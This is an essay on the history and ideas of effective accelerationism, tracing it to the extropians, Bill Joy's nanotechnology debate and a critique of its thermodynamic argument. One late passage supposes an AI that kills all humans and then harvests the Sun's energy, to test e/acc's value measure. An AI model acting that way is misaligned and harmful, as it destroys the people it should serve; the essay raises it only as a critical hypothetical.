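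By that summer he was warning the extropians while hurrying toward AI himself. In *Present dangers to transhumanism*, Yudkowsky (1999) called many of them "naive technophiles". He complained that they expected nanotechnology to bring them a Mercedes, and that when he mentioned its military uses they repeated the words "active shields" like a spell. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, had pointed out that many subscribers did not expect a runaway AI. Finney cited Robin Hanson, who had argued that nobody knew how much harder it becomes to increase intelligence as one gets smarter. Yudkowsky answered that he saw no reason why a computer with a million times the raw power of a brain should get stuck near the human level. People still argue about this, but in 1999 they could do so on one email list without belonging to rival movements.

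The next day Yudkowsky asked the list how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, which works on nanotechnology, had found their first money and volunteers, adding that readers could surely guess why he wanted to know (Yudkowsky 1999, *History of ExI and Foresight?*). On January 1, 2000, he sent them *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000), a plan to reach the Singularity through open-source AI by 2010, provided that work started soon. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins.

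Émile Torres, a philosopher who criticizes both e/acc and EA, quotes an early mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence", in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose stated on the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" means benevolent. The two statements are compatible, because Yudkowsky wanted to build a kind superintelligence soon. He realized only later, between 2000 and 2003, that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

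The Singularity Institute turned to AI risk gradually. In April 2001, after it became a tax-exempt charity, Yudkowsky reported in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it was starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. By 2005 its staff were giving talks on AI as a threat to human survival. That winter the techno-optimist investor Peter Thiel promised to match up to $100,000 in donations. So the oldest institution in the AI risk movement began as a techno-optimist project funded by techno-optimists, and at first its founder argued mostly with other techno-optimists.

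The evidence about the philosopher Nick Bostrom is thinner. He helped write *The Transhumanist Declaration*, by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), with More, Bell (as Tom Morrow) and Natasha Vita-More, an artist who became a leading extropian, which is good evidence that he worked with the extropians. He was probably a member of the list, but *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which names him as a notable member, takes this from Wikipedia. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to make AI risk a respectable subject.

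Hanson's place among the extropians is clearer, since McClellan named him as chief among their thinkers in 1995. He too kept thinking about AI, but Yudkowsky never convinced him. In late 2008 the two debated at length in blog posts whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson, an economist, expected many projects to build on one another's advances, as companies do. MIRI later collected the posts as a book.

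The list's founder, Perry Metzger, ended up further from Yudkowsky's views than Hanson did. *Diminishing degrees of separation* (More 2001) confirms that Metzger started the list and points readers to 1991 in the institute's history. Metzger once posted enormous numbers of messages, but he then stopped completely, and by 2001 he had not visited for a while. His quarrel with Yudkowsky therefore took place mainly on Twitter, where he was one of Yudkowsky's most persistent critics in 2023. He claimed that EA billionaires had shaped AI policy in Europe and might do the same in the United States, and he urged supporters of AI to fight back. He later helped lead a lobbying group that did so.

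CryptoCoinsNews reported that Metzger called himself a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist" and described him as an extropian libertarian who had never compromised. His case is good evidence for the rebranding view, because he could join e/acc's side without changing his mind about technology or the state. But in 1991 there was no AI risk movement for him to oppose. Three decades later there was one, and its most famous member had once subscribed to his mailing list.

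### Bill Joy and the quarrel over nanotechnology

In 2000 the extropians faced their most serious critic, Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He feared that his own work on faster computers might help to replace the human species. Asparouhova thought that earlier technologists had usually promoted their inventions while others raised doubts, but Joy was an exception.

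In 1998, Joy heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue that people would merge with robots. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired*, compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with nuclear weapons and concluded that the three technologies were harder to control. A bomb explodes once, whereas a modified virus, a nanomachine or a robot might copy itself. In the "gray goo" scenario, for example, tiny replicators escape from a laboratory and consume everything alive. Building a bomb also takes rare materials and a large program, but Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough for the newer technologies, so a few people could cause mass destruction. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030.

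Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, or giving up research on the most dangerous technologies. He had considered less drastic answers and rejected them. If a few people escaped into space, they would leave most of humanity behind and might take the danger with them. Defensive nanomachines could attack the living world they were supposed to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. His model for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which the treaty of 1972 extended to other countries. He admitted that inspections would be more difficult, because companies were doing the work and would want to keep their secrets. Scientists and engineers would need an oath like the one doctors take, and the courage to report violations even if doing so ended their careers.

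Most extropians were not persuaded. In March 2000 More replied to a subscriber who called Joy's essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it strange only that Joy had written it. *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* distinguished the end of "humanity as we know it" from the end of every intelligence that resembles ours, which mattered to people who hoped to become something other than human. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) hoped humanity might go on to tame the galaxy, but thought it would most likely muddle through with a few major catastrophes.

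More wrote the fullest reply to Bill Joy, Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). That May, he also sent it to the media as a press release titled *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that could cure or defend them, and that forcing them to would take a dictatorship. If only the careful countries held back, he said, they would disarm themselves and leave the technology to everyone else. He therefore wanted open societies to develop technology faster and work harder on defenses.

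He also argued that during any delay, billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure, and would go on dying of old age, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity". He wrote that relinquishment would not necessarily be right even if it improved the odds of survival, because he thought survival alone was an inadequate goal.

E/acc supporters still argue that a ban would require tyranny, that restraint helps the worst people and that delay kills. All three arguments appeared in one essay by More 22 years before the first e/acc tweet, so very little of the case against slowing down is new. Its weak points are also the same. Going faster helps only if defenses can keep up with attacks, which Joy denied and Yudkowsky had doubted since the argument about diamond walls. The advice also works best against malicious people, because if a careful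 laboratory can lose control of an AI by accident, it gains no safety by building one first.

Unlike e/acc's founders, Max More took this kind of accident seriously. He thought genetic engineering was an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. He wrote that extropians had already discussed "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI", and he wanted more thought about how to limit it. Truthdig quotes Verdon as putting the chance of such a catastrophe at "zero or near zero". In 2000 a leading techno-optimist could treat dangerous AI as a problem for techno-optimists to solve, but in 2023 the same opinion could get him called a doomer on Twitter.

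A year after Joy's essay, the extropians set up an organization to oppose people like him. *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* (Angelica, 2001) reported that Natasha Vita-More had announced the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, at the Extropy Institute's conference in San Jose. It was meant to unite groups that would defend genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. Vita-More listed its opponents, whom she called neo-Luddites: Joy, Greenpeace, the Green Party, the foundation of the activist Jeremy Rifkin, and the people then protesting at a biotechnology conference in San Diego.

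The mood at the conference was much like that of e/acc's tweets. Ronald Bailey of the libertarian magazine *Reason* attacked the precautionary principle, which he summed up as regulating first and asking questions later. Robert Bradbury was applauded for saying that people who opposed these technologies had the blood of billions on their hands. A psychiatrist who worked for a cryonics company advised the opponents to get therapy. Vita-More was milder and told Angelica that many of the opponents' concerns were valid to a degree.

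Pro-Act is the best evidence that e/acc's hostility to a named opponent is not new. In 2001 the extropians had a list of enemies, an insulting word for them and a new organization to fight them, and AI was among the technologies they meant to defend. But this quarrel mattered less to the extropians than the quarrel with the AI risk movement does to e/acc. Extropianism was 13 years old by then, and its magazine had published many ideas that did not depend on opposing groups like Greenpeace.

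The neo-Luddites also had little in common, and most of them probably didn't see themselves as one movement. Greenpeace opposed modified crops, religious conservatives opposed cloning and Joy feared extinction. They sometimes cooperated, as when environmentalists and opponents of abortion both supported a bill in Congress to ban human cloning. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* later counted the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush on medicine and biology, among the neo-Luddites.

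By 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organization that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, was calling for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Like the later calls for a pause in AI, this concerned a single technology and came before any disaster. But the ETC Group worried as much about untested particles and corporate power as about machines that copy themselves. Governments did not adopt the moratorium, and at the end of 2003 the United States passed a law to spend billions of dollars on nanotechnology research.

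Joy never had a movement behind him. He had raised his concerns at two Aspen Institute events and suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up. "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers", he wrote, and he complained that many people who knew about them stayed silent. The Foresight Institute, which the engineer Eric Drexler had started in the late 1980s, studied how nanotechnology could go wrong. It also promoted nanotechnology, so the extropians considered it an ally, and More scolded Joy for ignoring its work.

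E/acc faces a much more powerful opponent. The AI risk movement has more than a thousand full-time workers and a funder that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some of these workers are inside the companies that build AI, where they can test a model before its release or argue for a delay. Joy was as senior as anyone in the computer industry, but Sun did not make viruses or nanomachines. He could not have delayed any experiment in the fields he feared most, so techno-optimists would have lost very little by ignoring him completely.

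### A family dispute

Torres argues in Truthdig that e/acc and the AI risk movement are closely related. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group their common ancestors under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading through the universe and redesigning it), rationalism, effective altruism (EA) and longtermism. On a map of ideologies five feet square, Torres would put e/acc and EA about an inch apart, and both about three feet from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers.

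Torres is really comparing effective accelerationism with longtermism, since many effective altruists care more about fighting malaria than about settling other galaxies. The comparison rests on what the leaders of the two movements have published. Verdon wants civilization to spread to the stars and use ever more energy. Toby Ord, a founder of EA, calculated in *The Precipice* how much energy a civilization could draw from the whole universe. William MacAskill has written that if future people live well enough, a civilization twice as large is twice as good. MacAskill and Verdon both consider stagnation a serious danger, and both movements want conscious beings to survive.

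The longtermists are no more committed to preserving the human body than e/acc's founders are. Ord thinks that keeping humanity as it is forever might waste most of its potential, and Bostrom would count a permanent ban on changing human nature as a possible catastrophe in itself.

The three remaining disagreements are over how likely AI is to kill everyone, whether governments should regulate it, and whether the final goal is to use energy or to create as much value as possible. Torres considers them minor and calls the conflict a family dispute. The movements' history supports this description better than the map of ideologies does, because anyone can read Yudkowsky's messages to the extropians, while distances on the map are a matter of taste.

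Giulio Prisco, the veteran extropian who welcomed e/acc in Turing Church, considered joining it. Extropianism had excited him in the 1990s, and in December 2023 he wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes". He looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none, although he preferred a mood of calm contemplation, for which he suggested the label "slow/acc". Torres cites Prisco's testimony, but Prisco can speak for only some of the former extropians. Yudkowsky, who was on the same extropian mailing list, thinks e/acc's program could kill everyone.

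People in the AI risk movement often admit that their views are close to e/acc. When someone on Twitter asked for a version of e/acc that left out nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI warfare and mass surveillance, Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that there was already a word for this, "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, said that he was a doomer and also "basically e/acc" about everything except the attempt to build human-level AI. Truthdig quotes both men to show how little the two movements differ.

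Bensinger and Shear's remarks support the opposite conclusion just as well. People can share a background and a goal without agreeing about nearly everything. Bensinger and Shear make only one exception to their optimism, but it is for the technology that e/acc cares about most, and they make it because they think everyone might die.

How close the two sides look also depends on what is being decided. Someone who dislikes the idea of filling the universe with digital minds can reasonably reject both, as Torres does. But if a legislature is deciding whether to make AI companies test their models before release, an AI ethics campaigner and a doomer might well both support the requirement, and an e/acc supporter would oppose it.

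The shared origin of e/acc and the AI risk movement therefore supports the rebranding view of e/acc's ideas, but weakens that view when applied to the dispute between them. Much of what e/acc believes came from a tradition that its opponents share, so those beliefs are hardly original. But the extropians argued mostly with people who disliked their goals. No earlier group of techno-optimists had a large, well-funded opponent that wanted the same cosmic future and thought that hurrying would destroy it.

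Some critics of AI now want opposition from outside the movements that grew out of the extropians. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that humanists should lead instead of effective altruists, who are too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let machines inherit the world. If they do, e/acc's opponents will be much more like Bill Joy, who wanted humans to stay in charge and did not want to become a robot.

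## The thermodynamic argument

Max More had already made most of e/acc's case against slowing down when he answered Bill Joy in 2000, but he did not claim that the laws of physics favored growth. Jezos and bayeslord open *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with that claim, which is the part of e/acc that looks least like 1990s optimism.

It depends on two terms from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as the chemical energy in food. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer sees, and it rises as energy spreads out in the form of heat. The argument in the *Notes* has six main steps:

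1. Life began through Jeremy England's dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself so that it can draw energy from its surroundings and use it to preserve and copy itself.
2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy and turning it into entropy.
3. More copies use up more free energy, so evolution, which favors whatever copies itself best, is a special case of step 2.
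4. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it lets living things notice patterns that help them get resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence is large and layered enough.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that consist of many people. Capitalism moves resources to those that are useful to civilization, so it is a form of intelligence too.
6. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of larger and smarter civilizations.

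Step 2 matters most, because it turns a theory about how life could begin into a prediction about the future of everything. Verdon repeated it in December 2023 in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, where he called configurations of matter that dissipate more heat "exponentially more likely" and credited England's theory. He pointed out that a person produces much more heat than a rock of the same mass. A resting person even gives off several thousand times as much heat per kilogram as the Sun. Living things are clearly good at using up free energy, but step 2 also requires that outcomes that use up more of it are more likely.

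### England's inequality

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, worked out how much heat a living thing must release when it copies itself. *The Journal of Chemical Physics* published the final version in 2013. England started from the fact that collisions between atoms can run backward as well as forward. In principle, two bacteria could turn back into one bacterium and the food that went into making the other. Nobody has ever seen this happen, and England showed that the less likely the reversal is, the more entropy the original division has to produce. The general formula is:

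Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(p/r)

- Q is the average heat that the change releases into its surroundings.
- T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For a growing bacterium, kT is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
- ΔS is the change in the system's internal entropy, which is negative if the system becomes more orderly.
- p is the forward probability, here the chance that a system with one bacterium will have two after a given time.
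- r is the reverse probability, the chance that a system with two bacteria will be back to one bacterium and the original food after the same length of time.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The left side is the total entropy that the change produces, inside and outside the system. If a change is a thousand times as likely to run forward as backward, it must produce at least ln 1,000 (about 6.9) units of entropy. England's 2012 version left out p, but this omission makes almost no difference for a bacterium that is nearly certain to divide. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) derives the version with both probabilities.

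England applied the formula to an RNA molecule that copies itself in the laboratory by joining smaller pieces. The molecules double in number in about an hour, and RNA has a half-life of about four years. He treated the change in internal entropy as negligible and used the ratio of the two times for p/r. He then repeated the calculation for a hypothetical version made of DNA, which is far more durable.

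| | RNA | DNA (imaginary) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Half-life | 4 years | 30 million years |
| Half-life divided by doubling time | about 35,000 | about 260 billion |
| Natural logarithm of that ratio | 10.5 | 26.3 |
| Minimum heat, as England gives it | 7 kcal/mol | 16 kcal/mol |
| Heat that the reaction releases | about 10 kcal/mol | about 10 kcal/mol |

Kilocalories per mole measure the energy for a fixed, very large number of molecules. At body temperature the minimum for RNA is about 6.5, not 7, but this doesn't affect the comparison. The reaction releases enough heat for RNA to copy itself once an hour but too little for DNA, which by the same formula could double at most once every two or three years. England found this intriguing because other researchers already suspected that life began with RNA.

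For the bacterium *E. coli*, he estimated the reverse probability from how long the bonds in its proteins take to break on their own, about 600 years. He concluded that a dividing cell releases less than three times the minimum heat.

Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's relation by a different method and judged that it was based on serious physics. Kolchinsky also accepts the general formula, but he thinks England misapplied it to living things. RNA releases a small molecule, pyrophosphate, as it forms, so a true reversal has to take the pyrophosphate back. England used the rate at which water breaks RNA, a separate reaction with different products. When pyrophosphate is plentiful, the true reversal can take as little as a minute per unit of RNA, compared with England's figure of four years.

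The bacterium raises a similar problem. *E. coli* cells don't turn back into food, but about one in 2,000 dies in each generation. Substituting that death rate for the reverse probability lowers the minimum to 7.6 units of entropy, while a real division produces about 330 billion.

Kolchinsky also argues that England's model describes an impossible replicator, one that both multiplies and turns back into its ingredients at a constant rate per copy. A molecule that speeds up its own formation speeds up the reverse reaction by the same factor. In the simplest case, the reversal requires two copies to meet, so its rate grows with the square of the number of copies. England's inequality may therefore imply very little about how fast real organisms grow, and e/acc's founders apply his ideas to whole civilizations.

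### Why more heat does not make a future likelier

England's inequality sets a minimum amount of entropy that a hard-to-reverse change must produce. Producing more entropy does not by itself make such a change more likely, just as a trip to the Moon requires a certain amount of fuel, but burning more does not by itself make anyone more likely to get there.

The ratio p/r also compares a change only with its own reversal, not with other possible changes. Suppose a chemical mixture has a 0.5 chance of turning into substance A within an hour, and A has a 0.005 chance of turning back. The ratio is 100, so the change must produce at least 4.6 units of entropy. Suppose the mixture also has a 0.001 chance of turning into substance B, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning back. That ratio is a million, so the minimum is 13.8 units. A is 500 times as likely as B, even though B's minimum is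 three times as high. England's example shows the same thing, because the imaginary DNA molecule would have to release more heat than RNA and so could not replicate as fast.

Ruelle mentions the consequence of the inequality that comes closest to step 2, namely that a replicator which dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow faster". If durability and internal entropy stay the same, more heat raises the limit on growth. Whether the replicator gets near that limit depends on other factors.

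England went further in "Statistical Physics of Adaptation", a 2016 paper with two colleagues, which the *Notes* cite. The paper compares two possible outcomes, as step 2 requires. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the result, which applies to matter that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force does work on it. Four things determine which outcome is likelier. An outcome has an advantage if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, and also if the paths to it are easy to travel in both directions. It has a further advantage if those paths dissipate more work on average, and if they all dissipate about the same amount.

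Dissipation favors an outcome if everything else is equal, and Verdon is right that the effect is exponential. But how easily an outcome can be reached also has an exponential effect. If an outcome gains 5 units in the exponent over its rival from dissipation but loses 8 because it is harder to reach, it is e³, or about 20, times less likely than its rival.

England's theory also applies only to systems with an outside source of energy. The Earth has the Sun, but the universe as a whole has no known outside source, so the theory doesn't apply to it. This is a serious problem for people who want to follow the will of the universe.

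Even on Earth, life may not increase dissipation by much. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the example of a tree on a plot of ground that only light and heat can enter or leave. The leaves turn sunlight into sugar, the tree burns the sugar, and all the energy ends up as heat. Without the tree, the sunlight would heat the soil directly, and the total would differ slightly because leaves and bare soil reflect different amounts of light. Mercury, which has no life, is smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, and it turns roughly as much sunlight into heat as the Earth does.

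Jezos and bayeslord also leave out reaction rates. Thermodynamics determines which changes can happen on their own, but not how soon. At ordinary pressure, diamond has more free energy than graphite, yet diamonds last because rearranging their atoms would require breaking very strong bonds. Uranium held enormous energy in the ground for billions of years, but hardly any of it split in a chain reaction until people built reactors in the 1940s. *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019) describes research on mixtures in which self-copying reactions compete with others that waste the ingredients. Efficient copying required the right conditions as well as a supply of energy. A law that delayed a technology would similarly change the conditions, without violating any principle of physics.

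Some researchers outside e/acc defend something close to step 2. *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems* (2026) uses a principle of maximum energy dissipation to explain evolution, from the first self-copying molecules to modern technology. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) applies a similar principle to the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilizations by energy use. A Type I civilization uses as much energy as its planet receives from its star, a Type II the star's whole output, and a Type III the energy of a galaxy. On this theory, civilizations climb the scale because nature selects the available paths that use up free energy fastest.

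If this principle were correct, it would greatly help e/acc. But it goes well beyond the second law of thermodynamics, which requires total entropy to increase without requiring it to increase as fast as possible. It also covers only the available paths, and in human affairs those depend partly on what people decide to build and permit.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) comes closest to e/acc's conclusion, since it rejects any halt to the growth of AI and calls growth one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe". It then defends AI by arguing that it could greatly reduce the heat that the rest of civilization gives off. That hope is sensible, but it is hard to square with the belief that the universe's goal is to produce more heat.

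### Fisher's theorem

The case for markets in the *Notes* uses a different scientific result, Ronald Fisher's theorem about natural selection. Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1.0, meaning an average of 1.0 offspring each, and the other half has a fitness of 1.2. The mean fitness is 1.1. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In the next generation the fitter type makes up 0.6/1.1, or about 54.5 percent, of the population, and the mean rises to about 1.109. The increase of about 0.009 equals the variance divided by the mean.

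This is correct, but a population with more variance is not necessarily better off. If the weaker type had a fitness of 0.6, the variance would be 0.09 and the mean would rise from 0.9 to 1.0 in one generation. That is 11 times as fast as in the first population, but the mean would still be lower. Similarly, a country full of bad companies can improve quickly and still be worse off than one with better companies.

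Selection also uses up variance. As the fitter type takes over, mean fitness approaches 1.2 and then stops rising, and Fisher's theorem does not explain where new types come from. Fisher was concerned with inherited differences and the effect of selection alone, apart from environmental change. Companies don't inherit their qualities as organisms do, and they constantly change their environment, for example by buying competitors or lobbying for favorable laws.

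Verdon told Manifold that the amount of variance in a population limits how fast it can adapt, which is a more careful claim than saying that variance is good. His claim supports keeping some variety in an economy, but not maximizing it.

### From what happens to what should happen

Even if physics did favor growth, people could still ask whether to help it along. Philosophers usually credit David Hume with the point that a statement about what is does not by itself imply what ought to be. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills the nutrients in her body to return to the soil.

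*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that infant death was just as natural, and people decided to reduce it. Its simpler objection is that someone who falls out of an airplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if people can choose whether to follow the will of the universe, that will can't be very strong.

The wording also changes between steps 2 and 6. In the first part of the *Notes*, matter converts free energy into entropy. In the later passage on the will of the universe, civilizations convert free energy into "utility", which Jezos and bayeslord do not define. They need the change because entropy would be a terrible goal. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, and by the LessWrong post's calculation, throwing a supply of nutrients into a black hole as heavy as a star produces far more entropy than feeding it to bacteria would. Someone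 who wanted to maximize entropy would therefore look for a way to throw the Earth into a black hole. Jezos and bayeslord obviously don't want that, so they must value something that does not follow from their physics.

Verdon has a better answer now than he had in 2022. He told Manifold that things last by capturing free energy, and that captured free energy is therefore a good measure of progress. This argument doesn't require the universe to have a will. Almost everyone wants something to last, such as their children, their country or an idea, and none of these can last without energy. On this reading, "accelerate or die" is practical advice to people who already want to survive.

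But the advice doesn't follow from the need for energy. A civilization needs enough energy to feed itself, and perhaps a lot more to deflect an asteroid, which is one of Verdon's examples. It could meet those needs without growing as fast as possible. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for hundreds of millions of years on very little energy. Verdon himself said in the interview that a population that never changes becomes unfit and dies out, but one that changes very quickly loses its connection to what it was trying to preserve. If so, the best speed is somewhere in between, and his argument gives no reason to change as fast as possible.

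Verdon also prefers persistence to happiness as a goal. He thinks pleasure and pain are noisy signals of how likely a person is to survive and have descendants, so people who pursue the signal end up with slot machines, TikTok and drugs. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who cares only about pleasure, though Verdon admitted he did not know whether all effective altruists do. But captured energy is also only a signal, and one reader of the LessWrong post compared relying on it to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write. Slot machines and TikTok have also done very well in the kind of competitive market Verdon recommends.

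Verdon said in an interview that when rationalists ask him why he wants to maximize suffering, he answers that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. Yet in the same interview he opposed the doomers' plans partly because they would cause "a lot of suffering". He seems to care about suffering as much as most people do, and that concern doesn't come from thermodynamics.

Verdon hopes to make the theory more rigorous in peer-reviewed papers with colleagues of Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist. Friston also writes about free energy, but he mostly uses the term for a measure of how badly a brain's expectations fit what it senses, which he thinks brains try to keep low. Verdon wants civilization to capture more of the free energy in sunlight and fuel. He believes the two quantities are correlated and will need to explain how in the papers.

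England has no well-known public position on e/acc. His 2012 paper does not support the idea that matter has a will. He wrote that physicists cannot attribute any more agency to the atoms in a bacterium than to those in the sugar it eats. He added that self-replication exists only relative to an observer, who first has to decide what counts as a copy. Someone therefore has to choose which patterns are interesting before the equations are useful.

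### Whether selection favors conscious minds

Jezos and bayeslord want the "light of consciousness/intelligence" to spread, so a takeover by unconscious machines would be a disaster by their standards. They expect conscious minds to outcompete such "zombies" for thermodynamic as well as evolutionary reasons.

However, selection acts on what things do, so an unconscious machine that planned, traded and built exactly as well as a conscious one would survive just as often. If consciousness used extra energy, the unconscious machine would have the advantage. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that life is "a sort of fire that seeks out free energy", and fire uses up free energy very effectively without being conscious.

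The founders could fall back on step 4 and say that any sufficiently intelligent machine would be conscious. Then there would be no highly intelligent zombies for selection to favor or eliminate. But they only assume that this threshold exists, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine has crossed it. The claim could be true, but thermodynamics gives no reason to believe it, and the whole future they hope for depends on it.

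### Extropy and entropy

The extropians also used the vocabulary of thermodynamics, but they opposed entropy, whereas Jezos and bayeslord favor matter that produces more of it. Tom Bell coined "extropy" in 1988 as a counterpart to entropy, and Max More defined it in terms of intelligence, information, order, vitality and the capacity to improve. They meant it as a metaphor, not a new physical quantity. Entropy stood for decay, aging and death, which the extropians hoped to defeat.

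The extropians and e/acc's founders can both be right about the physics. A living thing keeps itself in order by releasing heat, much as a refrigerator keeps its inside cold by warming the kitchen. The extropians cared about the order inside, while e/acc's founders start from the energy that flows through.

The difference matters when engineers make something more efficient. If a new chip did the same work with half the energy, an extropian would call that progress. By Verdon's measure, it would be progress only if people used the savings to run more chips or capture more energy in some other way. He expects they would. Extropic, whose name is the adjective from "extropy", is trying to make chips that use much less energy than today's.

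Verdon and the extropians differ more sharply over death. Verdon told Manifold that he favors longer lives, but that if immortality were best for evolution, people would already be immortal. Some extropians would have called him a "deathist" for this. He doesn't apply this reasoning consistently, since in the same interview he recommended engineering human genes for life on Mars, which evolution hasn't done either.

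At least one former extropian didn't mind that e/acc had reversed the extropians' view of entropy. In Turing Church, Giulio Prisco called the *Notes* the most interesting of e/acc's founding texts and quoted its passages on dissipative adaptation and the will of the universe.

Earlier thinkers had already used energy in this way. In 1912 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed an "energetic imperative", the principle that people should use energy rather than waste it. In 1922 the American mathematician Alfred Lotka suggested that natural selection tends to increase the flow of energy through living things as long as there is unused energy to capture. Jezos and bayeslord added England's more recent physics and Land's idea of capitalism as intelligence. The extropians did not have this combination, and they valued order, whereas the *Notes* start from dissipation. So e/acc's cosmology is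 new compared with the techno-optimism of the 1990s, although most of its parts are older.

### Whether the hostility depends on the physics

Most of e/acc's disagreement with the AI risk movement does not depend on thermodynamics. The argument that regulators know too little, for example, does not rely on England's work. Andreessen left physics out of his definition of e/acc, and Verdon accepted that definition. An engineer can also oppose the movement simply because it might get his product banned.

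The physics makes some of the hostility hard to understand. In 2026 Verdon said that nobody has the power to stop progress, but he also said that without e/acc's resistance to regulation the outcome would probably have been bad. His answer to this, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, was that physics makes a grander future statistically likely and that "we can make it so". But then human choices matter a great deal, and people have to argue about them in the usual way.

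Someone who shared Verdon's goal could also side with the AI risk movement. If a civilization could capture energy for a billion years, it would lose about one hundred-millionth of the total by postponing its expansion for ten years. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than one in a hundred million. In 2003 Nick Bostrom made much the same calculation with future lives instead of energy, and concluded that safety should come before speed. Verdon can reply that the risk is practically zero or that a delay would not reduce it, but he needs evidence about AI and politics to support those claims.

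The cosmology does change what counts as losing everything. If an AI killed all humans and then built solar collectors around the Sun, the AI risk movement would see a catastrophe, but by the measure of captured energy it would be an enormous success. Verdon doesn't want this. He told Manifold that he hopes for a "symbiotic outcome" between people and machines, and he expects many kinds of minds to coexist. But if captured energy is what matters, he has no reason to prefer that future to one in which the machines capture as much energy alone.

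## Working AI systems and the disputes of 2023

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Many extropians looked forward to this, but they had nothing resembling a superhuman machine. By 2023, effective accelerationists could talk to a chatbot that passed law exams, and thousands of people had signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training stronger models.

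E/acc may therefore be new only because AI now works. Recent AI uses deep learning, in which a large network of simple units adjusts the strength of its connections until its output fits a huge number of examples. But e/acc might be much the same without working AI, because earlier techno-optimists based their optimism on other technologies.

### What optimists could point to in the 1990s

The AI forecasts of that time were mostly about hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988) the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human mind needs about ten trillion calculations a second, and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed by 2030. Ray Kurzweil made similar calculations in 1999 and expected machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029. Forecasters could offer skeptics evidence such as faster chips, dictation software that often misheard people, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat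 the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess.

The hardware arrived early. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do more than ten trillion calculations a second, but nobody thought it had a mind. Although Moravec had by then raised his estimate of the speed needed tenfold, speed alone was clearly not enough. AI also needed a method for turning speed into ability, which the forecasters of the 1990s did not have.

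Optimists about the internet didn't need such a forecast, because people were already using it. It had about 16 million users at the end of 1995 and about 250 million four years later. Optimists still exaggerated its growth. The telecommunications company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing twelvefold each year, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it roughly doubled each year. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) recalls that the stock analyst Mary Meeker moved markets with slides about the growth of online shopping and advertising. Her audience could already try online shopping for themselves, for example by buying a book.

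Working AI was new to techno-optimism in 2022, but techno-optimists had already fought governments over other working technology. The United States once classed encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Programmers campaigned for the right to share it across borders, as The New Atlantis recounts. Open-source programmers also insisted that they should not be held liable for what other people did with their code. E/acc supporters now say much the same about open AI models.

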